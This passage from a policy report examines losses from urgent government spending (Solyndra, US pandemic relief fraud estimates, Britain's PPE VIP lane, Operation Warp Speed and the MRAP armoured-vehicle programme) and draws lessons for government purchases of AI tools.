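The Act's best-known failure was a loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar panel manufacturer in California. With a loan guarantee, the government bears the loss if the borrower can't repay. Solyndra was the first company to receive one under a programme that Congress created in 2005 and expanded in the Recovery Act, according to AP's *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*. In September 2009, seven months after the Act passed, the Energy Department guaranteed $535 million for a new factory. Two years later the company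 laid off 1,100 employees and filed for bankruptcy, and taxpayers lost more than $500 million.

After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information. For example, the company overstated its orders by at least $700 million when it claimed $2.2 billion, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015). The inspector general concluded that some Solyndra officials had been reckless at best and might have set out to deceive. The department also missed several chances to catch the problem because it did not look closely enough at information from Solyndra that would have cast doubt on the company's earlier claims.

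The Washington Free Beacon's *DOE Failed to Catch Solyndra's Misrepresentations* reported that the Justice Department decided not to bring criminal charges. The Solyndra loss was therefore left out of the $11.1 million total based on convictions, although it was about 45 times that amount. Adding it would raise the total to only about 0.2 percent of the $276 billion, so Devaney's "less than 1 percent" would still hold, but the $11.1 million is useless as an estimate of what the government lost.

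Solyndra shows a limit of the Board's methods, because a search for old convictions and tax debts might not have revealed an inflated order book. The company's failure doesn't prove the whole loan programme was a bad idea, since a lender backing new technology should expect some borrowers to fail.

### The centre closes and a successor starts again

Congress widened the Board's work to cover other federal spending, including relief after Hurricane Sandy, and postponed its closure to September 2015. More than 50 agencies and inspectors general used the analysis centre. In 2014 Congress authorised the Treasury to take over the centre, but it declined. The Treasury told GAO that the hardware was ageing, that it couldn't simply transfer the staff, and that it would have to renegotiate the data-sharing agreements and software contracts. It also lacked the Board's law enforcement powers, which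 had allowed the centre to handle sensitive evidence.

The council that coordinates federal inspectors general estimated that running the centre would cost about $10 million a year, and it didn't have the money. Some large inspector general offices planned to build their own tools, but officials at smaller ones told GAO they couldn't afford to. One board staff member told Government Executive (2015) that the staff had always thought of the centre as an "experiment".

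Less than five years later, in March 2020, Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, another panel of inspectors general, to oversee relief spending, and the committee had to build its own analysis centre. Dieffenbach (2026), who directs the committee, told Congress in *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* what might have happened if those tools had existed at the outset. The committee checked a random sample of identity records from successful applications to three relief programmes, and estimated that the programmes had paid about $79 billion to applications using potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. This is a better kind of estimate than the Recovery Board's, because a random sample can reveal fraud that nobody has prosecuted.

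Dieffenbach has an interest in showing that his committee's tools would have worked. Keeping the old centre open might not have prevented the theft, since its analysts concentrated on companies and grant recipients. But they had some experience with false identities. In one project, they found that veterans had claimed more than 16,000 dependants whose Social Security numbers matched those of dead people.

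The successor has lasted longer. In July 2025 Congress extended it to 2034 and gave it another $88 million. Its centre now draws on 70 data sources, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In the investigation of Blueacorn, a company that processed pandemic loans, the centre's analysts traced hidden connections among borrowers and expanded the list of potential subjects from 210 to 1,596.

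The committee's independence is less secure. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 240 to 181 for a bill that would move it into a new inspector general's office at the Treasury. According to Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026), most Democrats opposed the bill, partly because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general. President Trump had already fired nearly 20 inspectors general. The Recovery Board's model depended on inspectors general whom agencies couldn't easily ignore, and would be weaker without them.

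### How much would work for AI purchases?

The low losses may be due as much to where the money went as to oversight. The Board tracked $276 billion of the $812 billion, and the rest went to tax cuts, benefits and other spending. Medicaid, the long-established health programme for people on low incomes, was the largest grant programme. Some of the transport money reached states through existing formulas, and state officials chose the projects. Another $53.6 billion went into a new fund meant mainly to limit cuts to schools and other public services. Most of the officials spending this money were paying for things they had paid for before.

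Auditors found more trouble in programmes that were new to the people running them or had suddenly grown, such as home insulation and loan guarantees. All the programmes faced the same rush and the same Board, which suggests that experience made a difference, though audits aren't a random sample and can't prove it. AI purchases look more like the loan to Solyndra than like Medicaid, because officials are buying unfamiliar products from companies that know far more about them, and agencies have told GAO that they lack technical experts.

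The Recovery Board's tools would also be poorly suited to AI purchases. They were good at detecting who a recipient really was, but the identity of a supplier such as OpenAI or Microsoft is not in doubt. An agency buying their products needs to know whether the software works, whether the price is fair and whether staff will use it. The pandemic committee now faces a similar problem. Since 2025 it has also overseen programmes in a large spending law, and most of that money is for goods and services, including ships and munitions. Dieffenbach told Congress that his committee was still exploring how to help with risks such as rigged bids and substituted products, which require deeper analysis than identity theft.

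Other Recovery Act controls would be easier to copy. Congress could fund auditors in the same law that pays for the purchases, and agencies could publish what each supplier has received and delivered. Agencies could also give AI purchases their own accounting code, as they did for Recovery Act projects, so that researchers would no longer have to estimate federal AI spending from keyword searches.

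## Pandemic relief and protective equipment in the United States and Britain

In spring 2020 governments had to spend even faster than the United States had under the Recovery Act, and the analysis centre that had screened the Act's recipients no longer existed. The United States and Britain lost money in different ways. The US government sent benefits and loans to millions of people and firms before checking their claims, and criminals took a large share. Britain bought masks and gowns in a panicked market from suppliers it barely knew, and wasted most of the money, although known fraud accounts for very little of the loss.

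The British purchases have more in common with an AI contract than the American programmes do. The American programmes are still useful because auditors estimated the fraud statistically instead of waiting for convictions.

### Unemployment benefits

US states paid out roughly $900 billion in unemployment insurance during the pandemic. According to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), fraudsters probably took between $100 billion and $135 billion of the benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent. GAO used a statistical model to extrapolate from a sample of payments.

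The states had found far less, reporting $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments. They had recovered $1.2 billion of it, about 1 percent of what GAO thinks was stolen. GAO had earlier put the fraud at over $60 billion by applying the Labor Department's lowest estimate of the fraud rate in the regular programme to all the pandemic payments. It warned at the time that this method was crude because it assumed fraud was no more common in the emergency benefits than in the ordinary ones.

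The Labor Department objected to GAO's sampling and said GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", as reported in Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). But the department didn't dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic. Even if the true total is half of GAO's lower figure, the states have identified only about a tenth of the theft.

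By January 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general had secured just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges, so a total based on convictions, like the Recovery Board's, would have made unemployment insurance look almost free of fraud.

### $200 billion or $36 billion

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, paid out about $1.2 trillion through two programs. It made disaster loans directly. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, private lenders made the loans, and the government promised to forgive them if borrowers spent the money mainly on wages.

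Two estimates of fraud in these schemes appeared on the same day in June 2023. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 23-09* (2023) put potentially fraudulent payments at over $200 billion, at least 17 percent of the money. The SBA's own estimate was $36 billion, or 3 percent, according to Accounting Today's *Fraudulent COVID aid from the SBA*.

The two offices counted different things. The inspector general looked for warning signs, which, according to the legal news site Mondaq, included codes that the SBA or others had placed on suspicious accounts, hotline complaints, defaults, borrowers who never applied for forgiveness, and applications linked by the same phone number or bank account. The SBA counted only what it considered likely fraud. A bakery that borrowed honestly and then went under would also have defaulted, so the inspector general's total probably includes some honest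 borrowers. It probably also misses careful fraudsters who left none of these signs.

Neither office was neutral. The SBA was defending its own record, and its *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) stressed that 86 percent of the fraud began in the first nine months of the pandemic, before the Biden administration took office. The inspector general had enforcement work to justify.

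The true amount of fraud is probably well above the SBA's estimate of $36 billion, and possibly well below $200 billion. The inspector general reported that the government had already seized or received back nearly $30 billion. If the total fraud was $36 billion, the government had recovered about four-fifths of it, a far higher share than the roughly 1 percent of estimated unemployment fraud that the states recovered. Some of the $30 billion may have come from borrowers who hadn't cheated, so this isn't proof.

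The inspector general blamed the SBA for weakening or removing the controls that would have kept fraudsters out. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that $136 billion of the suspect money went out as disaster loans and $64 billion as paycheck loans. That is about a third of all the disaster loan money but only 8 percent of the paycheck loan money.

### Lenders with nothing to lose

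Within the paycheck programme, some lenders attracted far more suspicious loans than others. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) compared traditional lenders with "fintechs", firms that take and process applications online. They ran four tests on public records of more than ten million loans.

One test checked for businesses missing from official registers, and another for several businesses at the same home address. A third divided the loan by the number of employees to get an implied wage. Because loan size depended on payroll, an implausibly high wage suggests that the borrower inflated its payroll. The last test compared the number of jobs a borrower reported with the number it had given to another government programme.

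About 12 percent of loans, worth $64 billion, failed at least one test, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, which describes the work of two of its professors. The inspector general's figure for the same programme is also $64 billion, but the researchers and the inspector general may not have flagged the same loans. Among fintech lenders, 23 percent of loans failed at least one test, and seven further measures also pointed to fintechs. Banking Dive reported that in a 2021 draft, nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were fintechs.

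Failing a test doesn't prove fraud, since a legitimate sole trader may not appear on a register. Fintechs also probably reached small firms that banks had neglected, as the researchers acknowledged. But so many independent signs of misreporting at the same few lenders would be hard to explain away. Dishonest borrowers may have sought out the lenders with the weakest checks, but even then the weak checks would be part of the problem.

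The lenders had little reason to check applicants for fraud. They earned a processing fee on each loan and gave up that fee if they turned a doubtful applicant away, while the government bore the loss on fraudulent loans. CFO Dive put the fees at $36.2 billion, between 4 and 5 percent of the money lent.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the programme's designers deserve more of the blame than the fintechs. Blueacorn, whose borrowers the pandemic committee's analysts later traced, didn't exist before April 2020 and was set up to handle these loans, yet the government let it take part. The argument is fair and fits the evidence on disaster loans, which the SBA made directly, without paying lenders fees, and which had a much higher rate of suspected fraud. Fees based on loan volume made matters worse, but weak checks could do plenty of harm without them.

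Griffin and his colleagues also found that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start, which complicates the SBA's account that the problem was mostly over after nine months. Both findings can be true, because the SBA added up money across four schemes, while the researchers looked at one type of lender in one of them. Still, a control restored centrally didn't necessarily reach the firms handing out the money.

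### Britain's scramble for protective equipment

Britain's main loss came from buying goods. In March 2020 hospitals and care homes were running out of personal protective equipment (PPE) such as masks, gowns, gloves and goggles. Only a third of the masks in England's emergency stockpile were usable, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. Governments around the world were competing for the same goods, largely from China, and prices rose daily.

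Ministers asked the public and businesses for help in April, and the buying team received 25,000 offers in 15 weeks. The team tracked them in a single Excel spreadsheet that grew to about 1.4 million entries. Many of the buyers were experienced procurement officials from other departments who had never bought medical equipment.

Heather Hallett, a retired judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in *Module 5 Report* (2026) that British governments bought about £14.9 billion of PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Her inquiry took over 250 witness statements on procurement.

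### The priority lane

Many would-be suppliers skipped the web form and wrote to ministers, members of parliament (MPs) or senior officials, who passed the offers on and then kept asking for updates. In late March a senior health service official, Emily Lawson, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox with its own team. The team was originally called the High Priority and VIP Assessment Team, and the arrangement, which ran until May, became known as the VIP lane.

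Suppliers in the lane faced easier criteria at the first screening. The team aimed to contact them within 24 hours, and each had a dedicated caseworker who told them what was missing from their offers. Officials then applied the same technical and financial checks as they did to everyone else's offers. The head start mattered because buyers generally treated any offer more than two weeks old as out of date.

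The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for parliament, published the first success rates in November 2020. In the lane, 47 of 493 suppliers won contracts, about one in ten, compared with 104 of 14,892 outside it, fewer than one in a hundred. Officials were still finding companies they had missed five years after the purchases, and a minister corrected the number of winners in the lane to 52 in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). Hallett's newer figures are 54 of 430 in the lane and 160 of 15,194 outside it, which makes suppliers in the lane about 12 times as likely to win a contract. (She gives 13 times, apparently because she rounded the percentages first.)

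Officials hadn't recorded who referred more than half of the 493 suppliers. Of the recorded referrals, 144 came through ministers' private offices, 64 directly from MPs or peers outside the government, and 21 from officials, according to figures that a member of the public quoted in a request reproduced in the National Audit Office's *VIP lane PPE referrals* (2024).

These success rates don't prove favouritism. If established manufacturers were more likely to know a minister, their offers would have been better and deserved to win more often. Officials who ran the lane made this argument to Hallett and pointed out that lane contracts accounted for almost half of the money spent. How the contracts turned out is a fairer test, and the health department's data partly cover this.

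| | Priority lane | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers making offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13 percent) | 160 (1 percent) |
| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Value of contracts | £4.2 billion | About £4.4 billion |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 13 (11 percent) | 73 (28 percent) |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 (18 percent) | 19 (7 percent) |

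The lane's contracts more often went to middlemen and more often had quality problems, and the average price of each type of PPE was higher in the lane. But the department's records have gaps, and the averages aren't adjusted for contract date, delivery speed or product standard. The lane closed in May 2020, and more of its contracts date from the weeks when prices were highest. Haste in those weeks may also explain part of the quality gap. The data therefore don't establish that connections caused bad contracts, but they do undercut the officials' belief that a referral was a sign of quality.

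Nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence had made no checks on the supplier they recommended. Officials nonetheless treated the referrer's standing as information about the offer. The VIP lane's manager, Max Cairnduff, suggested in an April 2020 email giving some weight to the VIP lead when two leads were otherwise equal. Technical staff rejected the idea, and he later told the inquiry he had been wrong.

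The fashion company Meller Designs won seven PPE contracts worth about £164 million. Its owner had donated £3,250 to the leadership campaign of Michael Gove, a cabinet minister whose office forwarded the company's offer. In emails, officials described the owner as well connected and noted that he had Gove's ear. Gove told the inquiry that he had no influence over the award.

Another supplier, Ayanda Capital, won a £252.5 million contract for masks. One of its senior advisers had sat on a government trade board, and a trade official vouched for him. The form for new suppliers asked only about links to the health department and its agencies, so the company truthfully declared no conflict of interest.

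Of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts, 15 had links to the governing Conservative Party, and none of the others had links to another party. Opposition politicians also used the lane, but officials rejected all of the roughly 20 suppliers passed on by Rachel Reeves, then a Labour spokeswoman. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, and the audit office had earlier found no evidence that ministers took part in them, as The Independent's *Hundreds of firms fast-tracked for lucrative Covid contracts* reported. But the lane was inherently biased towards people who knew someone in government, and in 2022 the High Court ruled it unlawful because it broke the requirement to treat offers equally.

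The political damage has lasted. In October 2026, after a five-year legal fight, the British government released its full list of referrals. It names more than 30 senior Conservatives, including eight who were in the cabinet during the pandemic, according to Geoghegan and Corderoy (2026) in *Revealed*. Being on the list means only that a person forwarded an offer.

Staff in the testing programme also sorted offers from politicians and senior officials into a priority mailbox, along with other promising offers. About 16 percent of offers in that mailbox led to contracts, compared with 5.4 to 7.3 percent elsewhere. Priority offers also did better for PPE, by a wider margin. No witness could tell the inquiry why a political connection should make a test more credible.

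### More waste than fraud

The health department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud in buying PPE. Tom Hayhoe, whom the Treasury appointed in December 2024 to recover pandemic losses, put the figure at £324 million, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Beyond Covid fraud* (2026). That is about a thirtieth of the £10 billion that Hallett says the government wasted. Investigators have looked into very little, so there may be more fraud that nobody has found. The Serious Fraud Office received 195 referrals about PPE and test kits and has prosecuted nobody. Prosecutors in England and Wales knew of one criminal investigation, into the supplier PPE Medpro. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) says that Hallett is holding back her chapter on that company until any criminal case ends. But undiscovered fraud would have to be enormous to account for most of the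 waste.

Much of the waste came from buying without knowing how much PPE hospitals were using, what was in the warehouses or what was on its way. Buyers placed duplicate orders because they didn't trust any one supplier to deliver. Other countries did the same, which pushed prices up further. A government buying in that market would have overpaid even with perfect records, so better management could not have saved the whole £10 billion.

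Late testing made some of the losses permanent. Officials generally couldn't inspect goods until the goods reached Britain, and didn't finish checking them until June 2023. In an interim report, Hayhoe found that failed PPE contracts had cost £1.4 billion. Gowns were the worst case. UKPOL's *Government Releases Cost of Failed Covid Contracts* reports that 52 percent of them fell short of safety standards, and that the warranties had expired by the time anyone tested them. Public Finance's *Loss adjustment* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers once had disputes over 55 contracts worth £1.26 billion, and that eight worth £325 million remained by March 2026. Hayhoe agreed that £762 million in claims weren't worth pursuing because the government would probably lose.

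Britain's controls on PPE spending were weak in practice. The Treasury told the health department to make reasonable attempts not to pay more than 25 percent above the average price. Two finance officials had to approve almost every offer below £100 million. They handled four a day on average and sometimes 11, and the price data often didn't match the items on offer. One senior official told the inquiry that the price that mattered in the end was the one at which you could do a deal. Months later, the Treasury refused to approve £13 billion of PPE spending, but the department had already committed the money, so the refusal only left an irregularity in its accounts.

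Hayhoe's final report, *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025), put fraud and error across all of Britain's pandemic schemes at £10.9 billion. Much of it came from schemes that, like the American ones, paid first and checked later. These included Bounce Back Loans, which banks made to small firms with a government guarantee and which lost £1.88 billion to fraud. By July 2026 the government had recovered £1.8 billion, or 17 percent of the total, according to the Institute for Government (2026), a London think tank.

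### Would checking have cost lives?

Officials in both countries say they had to choose between losing money and allowing worse harm. The SBA credits its programmes with contributing to the recovery of 21 million private sector jobs. That figure covers the whole recovery, and many of those jobs would have returned when businesses reopened. Still, a firm that couldn't pay its staff in April 2020 might not have survived long enough for an official to check its tax records.

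Michael Horowitz, who chaired the US pandemic oversight committee, told ABC News that putting speed first was "the wrong choice". His case is stronger than the SBA's where checks were quick. Matching an applicant's details against existing records, as the Recovery Board's analysts did for companies, need not have delayed an honest applicant for long. The SBA's defence deserves more weight for slower checks, such as a review of payroll records.

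The defence of buying quickly is stronger in Britain. In March 2020 the Treasury minister Stephen Barclay approved a $20 million purchase despite what his office called "deep discomfort", because officials had told him there were two weeks of stock left. Hallett accepts that buying quickly was right and that the equipment arrived at the scale the crisis demanded. She also accepts that officials had no time for open competition, and the health department awarded all of its roughly 400 PPE contracts without it.

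Buying PPE did not require a priority lane. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought it in the same market without one, although they bought less and had fewer offers to sort. Hallett's procurement expert found no equivalent in any other country. The lane also slowed buying. It occupied some of the most experienced buyers, and according to an internal update in April 2020, VIP cases were blocking better offers from larger manufacturers.

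The Institute for Government's *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts* argued in 2020 that urgency made uncompetitive awards defensible in March and April, but that they were hard to justify afterwards. The PPE crisis had eased by June, but the department was still publishing contracts late. It missed the 30-day deadline for 504 of the 535 direct awards it made up to early October.

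Britain handled ventilators better than protective equipment. Expecting a severe shortage, the Cabinet Office paid manufacturers to design and build new models at the same time, knowing that some would fail. It relaxed the usual spending controls but put its own commercial specialists on the design projects and had defence cost analysts check reimbursement claims. It wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it didn't use. Hallett judged the looser controls appropriate because the buyers had accepted the risk of failure in advance and understood what the spending was meant to test.

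### What carries over to technology contracts

The largest American losses came from paying millions of people based on their own unverified claims, which an agency buying software doesn't do. The fraud rates of 11 to 17 percent are therefore a poor guide to the likely losses on AI contracts.

The lenders' fees are an exception, because any purchase through a middleman can create the same incentive. A reseller that earns a percentage on every software licence has no reason to check whether staff will use it. To correct this, the government can make the middleman share the loss, for example by tying part of the fee to how much staff use the software.

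Britain's PPE buyers had too many offers and too little expertise, so they relied on well-known names instead of an assessment. An agency buying AI with too few technical staff could easily do the same with a supplier recommended by a minister or a famous investor, even if nobody behaved corruptly. Its conflict-of-interest form could also leave out the connection if, like Ayanda's, it covers only links to the buying department.

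Officials can buy software licences without data on use, or test the software too late, just as they can with gowns. Software is easier to test than a gown on a ship from China because officials can try it before they pay. But they need a contract that lets them reject the product after a fair trial, and enough people to run the trial before that right expires.

Scarcity is usually less of a problem when governments buy AI tools than it was when they bought PPE. Britain paid high prices partly because nurses needed masks that week and every other country wanted the same ones. An agency that can't get its preferred chatbot can usually wait a month, so it has far less excuse to accept a poor contract. Britain lost two-thirds of its PPE money, but it would be unreasonable to predict the same loss for AI tools. A government competing for scarce chips without knowing how many it needs would be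 in a position more like that of the PPE buyers.

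## Operation Warp Speed and the armoured-vehicle programme: urgent purchases that delivered

Britain's ventilator programme paid for several designs knowing that some would fail. The United States used the same approach, with far more money, to get a Covid-19 vaccine through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments. The programme began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. In 2007 the Pentagon rushed to buy armoured trucks for Iraq, and within a year suppliers went from delivering ten a month to more than a thousand.

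Officials in both programmes were as rushed as those who bought fuel in Iraq or gowns in Britain, but they got products that worked. Both programmes also lost money, and some of those losses were deliberate.

### Paying early to save time

A company normally tests a vaccine on animals, then on small groups of people to check that it is safe, then on tens of thousands to see whether it prevents disease. It asks a regulator for approval and starts making the vaccine in bulk only after these tests. If the vaccine fails at any stage, the company avoids spending money on the later ones, but working in this order usually takes years.

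Warp Speed kept these steps but overlapped them. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) concluded that the companies had followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as running trial phases alongside each other and alongside animal studies. They also began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, so doses would be ready to ship as soon as the regulator authorised a vaccine but would be worthless if it failed.

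Nobody could know which vaccine would work, so officials backed several based on different technologies. A problem with one technology would not necessarily affect the others. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which no authorised vaccine had used before. It gives cells genetic instructions to make a harmless piece of the coronavirus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a modified virus to carry the instructions into cells, while Novavax and Sanofi used proteins.

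The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists what the government had committed to vaccine makers by March 2021. AstraZeneca was to receive $1.2 billion for 300 million doses, Novavax $1.6 billion for 100 million, and Sanofi and its partner GSK $2.04 billion for 100 million. Johnson & Johnson had a $1 billion contract for 100 million doses, on top of $456 million for development. By then regulators had authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but Sanofi's was still in early trials, and Merck had abandoned a vaccine that had received $38 million.

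The government took more risk in some vaccine contracts than in others. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine. In July 2020 it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. The order guaranteed Pfizer a buyer, and a failure would have cost taxpayers almost nothing. Where the government also paid for development and early manufacturing, it shared the loss if the vaccine failed.

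Officials relied heavily on other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most procurement rules. By March 2021 the defence, health and homeland security departments had used them to commit at least $12.5 billion to pandemic needs of all kinds, and GAO found that speed was a major reason for using them. The Defense Department awarded $7.2 billion of this through a single firm that manages a consortium, a group of companies and other organisations formed around one subject. Awarding the money this way saved time but made it harder to follow, and GAO found problems in how the agencies tracked the agreements.

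Warp Speed missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. At the end of that month the companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of what they were due to release by the end of March, according to Craven's (2021) summary of GAO's findings. But the target was very ambitious, and Americans had received 200 million doses by late April.

### Insurance and avoidable waste

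Merck's $38 million produced no usable vaccine, but it served as insurance. Officials accepted in advance that some vaccines would fail and paid for several so that the country would probably get at least one. An auditor who looked only at Merck's contract might mistake it for waste.

Avoidable waste is a loss that the buyer could have prevented at reasonable cost and that bought no protection against any risk. Warp Speed's clearest example is Emergent BioSolutions, a long-standing government contractor that made both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at a plant in Baltimore. In March 2021 it came to light that the company had contaminated one vaccine with material from the other, ruining 15 million doses.

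Congressional investigators later found far greater losses. The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* reports that poor quality control ruined about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021 and another 90 million after that, and that about 60 million more were going to expire in quarantine. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, adds 135 million doses made between August 2021 and February 2022, for a total of 525 million.

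The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) said that the Trump administration had given Emergent the contract despite the company's history of serious deficiencies. AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract in 2021. The investigators also found that the company had hidden evidence of quality problems from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors in February 2021, about six weeks before it told federal officials about the contamination. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reports that Emergent's spokesman said the company had been forthcoming with the FDA.

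Democrats chaired both House committees, so their criticism of a Republican administration deserves some caution. The plant also kept producing unusable doses after that administration left office. The number of doses is a poor measure of the cost to taxpayers. The $330 million is a firmer figure, though it may leave out money the government paid to the vaccine companies.

Someone could defend the Emergent contract as insurance too. Factories that could make vaccine were scarce in 2020, and reserving a flawed one might have been better than having none. That defence would be persuasive if officials had treated the plant as a gamble, for example by putting their own inspectors there or keeping the two vaccines in separate buildings. They knew enough about the company's record to foresee the failure, and the poor quality control made nobody safer.

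The insurance did limit the damage, because Pfizer and Moderna didn't depend on the Baltimore plant. Even so, officials can call almost any failed purchase a calculated risk afterwards. The claim is easier to believe if they said before paying which risks they were accepting and what they hoped to gain, as the British ventilator buyers did.

### Armoured trucks for Iraq

By 2008 homemade bombs caused about 75 percent of US casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military's standard light vehicle, the Humvee, has a flat underside close to the ground, so it takes the full force of a bomb in the road. A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast outwards.

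Marine commanders asked for 1,169 mine-resistant (MRAP) vehicles in February 2005. Headquarters decided that Humvees with extra armour were enough, and the first MRAP contract came 21 months after the request. In *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, Lamb (2017), a researcher at the National Defense University, cites the memoirs of Robert Gates, then defence secretary, who wrote that he learned of the issue by chance from a newspaper and that no senior official supported his plan for a crash programme. Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007, and the planned number grew to more than 16,000.

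The Marine Corps, which bought the vehicles for all the services, knew no single company could make enough of them. In January 2007 it signed contracts with nine suppliers and ordered four vehicles from each for testing. The 36 vehicles and related services cost $88 million. One company failed to deliver on time and lost its contract, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. Five companies eventually received nearly all the orders, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008).

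Testing continued during production. Early tests checked whether the vehicles protected their crews, and later ones used more powerful explosives and longer endurance runs. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before soldiers had tried them in realistic conditions. The vehicles protected their crews, but the tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every supplier's vehicles, and some of these problems required repairs after delivery.

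The Corps also bought 110 vehicles that it never sent to war, because tests exposed problems with the two suppliers' designs. These were less than 1 percent of the 14,173 vehicles on order, a small loss in return for an early start.

Sullivan (2009), a GAO director, told Congress in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* that four decisions behind the programme's success could work elsewhere. Officials used only proven technology, kept requirements to a minimum, made suppliers compete, and had the government fit the radios and other equipment. The last decision let manufacturers concentrate on the trucks while a naval centre in South Carolina worked out how to install each service's equipment. The centre took an average of 14 days to fit out each of the first ten vehicles. In the first week of March 2008 it processed 276, in an average of less than ten days each.

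The programme also had almost unlimited money and a priority rating that obliged companies to put its orders ahead of others. Both advantages would be hard to repeat. Some suppliers bought steel with their own money before they had orders, presumably because they could see how badly the Pentagon wanted the vehicles.

Monthly deliveries of the armoured vehicles rose from 10 in February 2007 to 1,189 in December. By July 2009 suppliers had produced 16,204 vehicles and the military had sent 13,848 to the war zones, at a production cost of about $22.7 billion. The first units entered service about eight months after the programme was approved, but the Pentagon had spent two years deciding whether to buy the vehicles.

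### Competition helped, but didn't settle the price

The Pentagon had earlier bought armoured vehicles from two companies without competition because officials believed that only these companies could deliver fast enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon faulted for delays on armored vehicles in Iraq* describes an inspector general's review of 15 contracts with them, worth $2.2 billion. One of the companies, Force Protection, missed its delivery schedules, and officials knew that other manufacturers might have supplied some vehicles sooner.

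Force Protection was also one of the nine suppliers in 2007, and it became one of the five main producers. By the end of that year the government had accepted 97 percent of the vehicles due under all the suppliers' original schedules. The comparison is imperfect, because the later programme also had more money and a higher priority. But it does count against the common argument that urgent buyers have no time for competition, since competition gave the Pentagon more factories in this case.

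Competition didn't guarantee a good price, though. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Procurement and Delivery of Joint Service Armor Protected Vehicles* (2009) praised the steps officials took to speed up delivery but found that they had not properly determined that the prices were fair. They had assumed that receiving several fixed-price offers was enough proof, and the Pentagon's procurement director agreed that this was a mistake. Officials also didn't ask one supplier for a discount on its growing orders, which may have cost the government $45.6 million. That is about half a percent of the $9.1 billion the government had committed by June 2008, but the inspector general's office thought the Pentagon had probably overpaid more widely, by an amount it could not determine.

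### More than a decade of scrapping

Officials first expected the armoured-vehicle fleet to be small and short-lived, so they hired the manufacturers to maintain it for a year. By 2008 they expected the vehicles to last 15 years. Buying from five suppliers let the programme use more factories, but their designs needed different parts and training. GAO warned that buying a weapon typically accounts for only about 28 percent of the cost of owning it. Congress had paid for most of the programme with emergency money outside the normal budget, so the military services hadn't had to plan for the remaining costs.

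The Pentagon kept buying armoured vehicles, including a lighter model for Afghanistan, where the first ones were too big for the mountain roads and weak bridges. It eventually bought between 25,000 and 28,000 vehicles, depending on the source, for $45 billion to $50 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2013) reported that by June 2013 the military no longer needed about 12,300 of 25,500 vehicles and was selling some as scrap in Afghanistan.

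Scrapping an MRAP there cost about $12,000, while shipping it home and rebuilding it cost $250,000 to $450,000, a Pentagon spokesman told West Hawaii Today. Defense News' *Majority of US MRAPs To Be Scrapped or Stored* (2014) reported that the Army planned to keep 8,585, most of them in storage or for training, and to get rid of 7,456.

Disposal of the vehicles has continued into 2026. In *DLA saves Army millions with Italy in-country MRAP demilitarization*, Joy (2026), writing for the Pentagon's logistics agency, describes 88 MRAPs that had sat in an Italian depot for more than 15 years. The Army first wanted to scrap them in Germany, at an estimated half a million dollars each. Officials then arranged to scrap them in Italy, with transport costing less than $3,000 per vehicle.

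Scrapping the trucks doesn't make the whole purchase a waste. An army may not need trucks bought for a particular war once it ends, and these had carried troops through years of bombing, unlike the G222 planes in Kabul. The surplus was avoidable to the extent that the Pentagon bought more vehicles than the war required or failed to plan for their storage and disposal. GAO pointed out the missing plan in 2008, when 14,173 vehicles were on order and the Pentagon still had time to act.

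### Did the trucks save enough lives?

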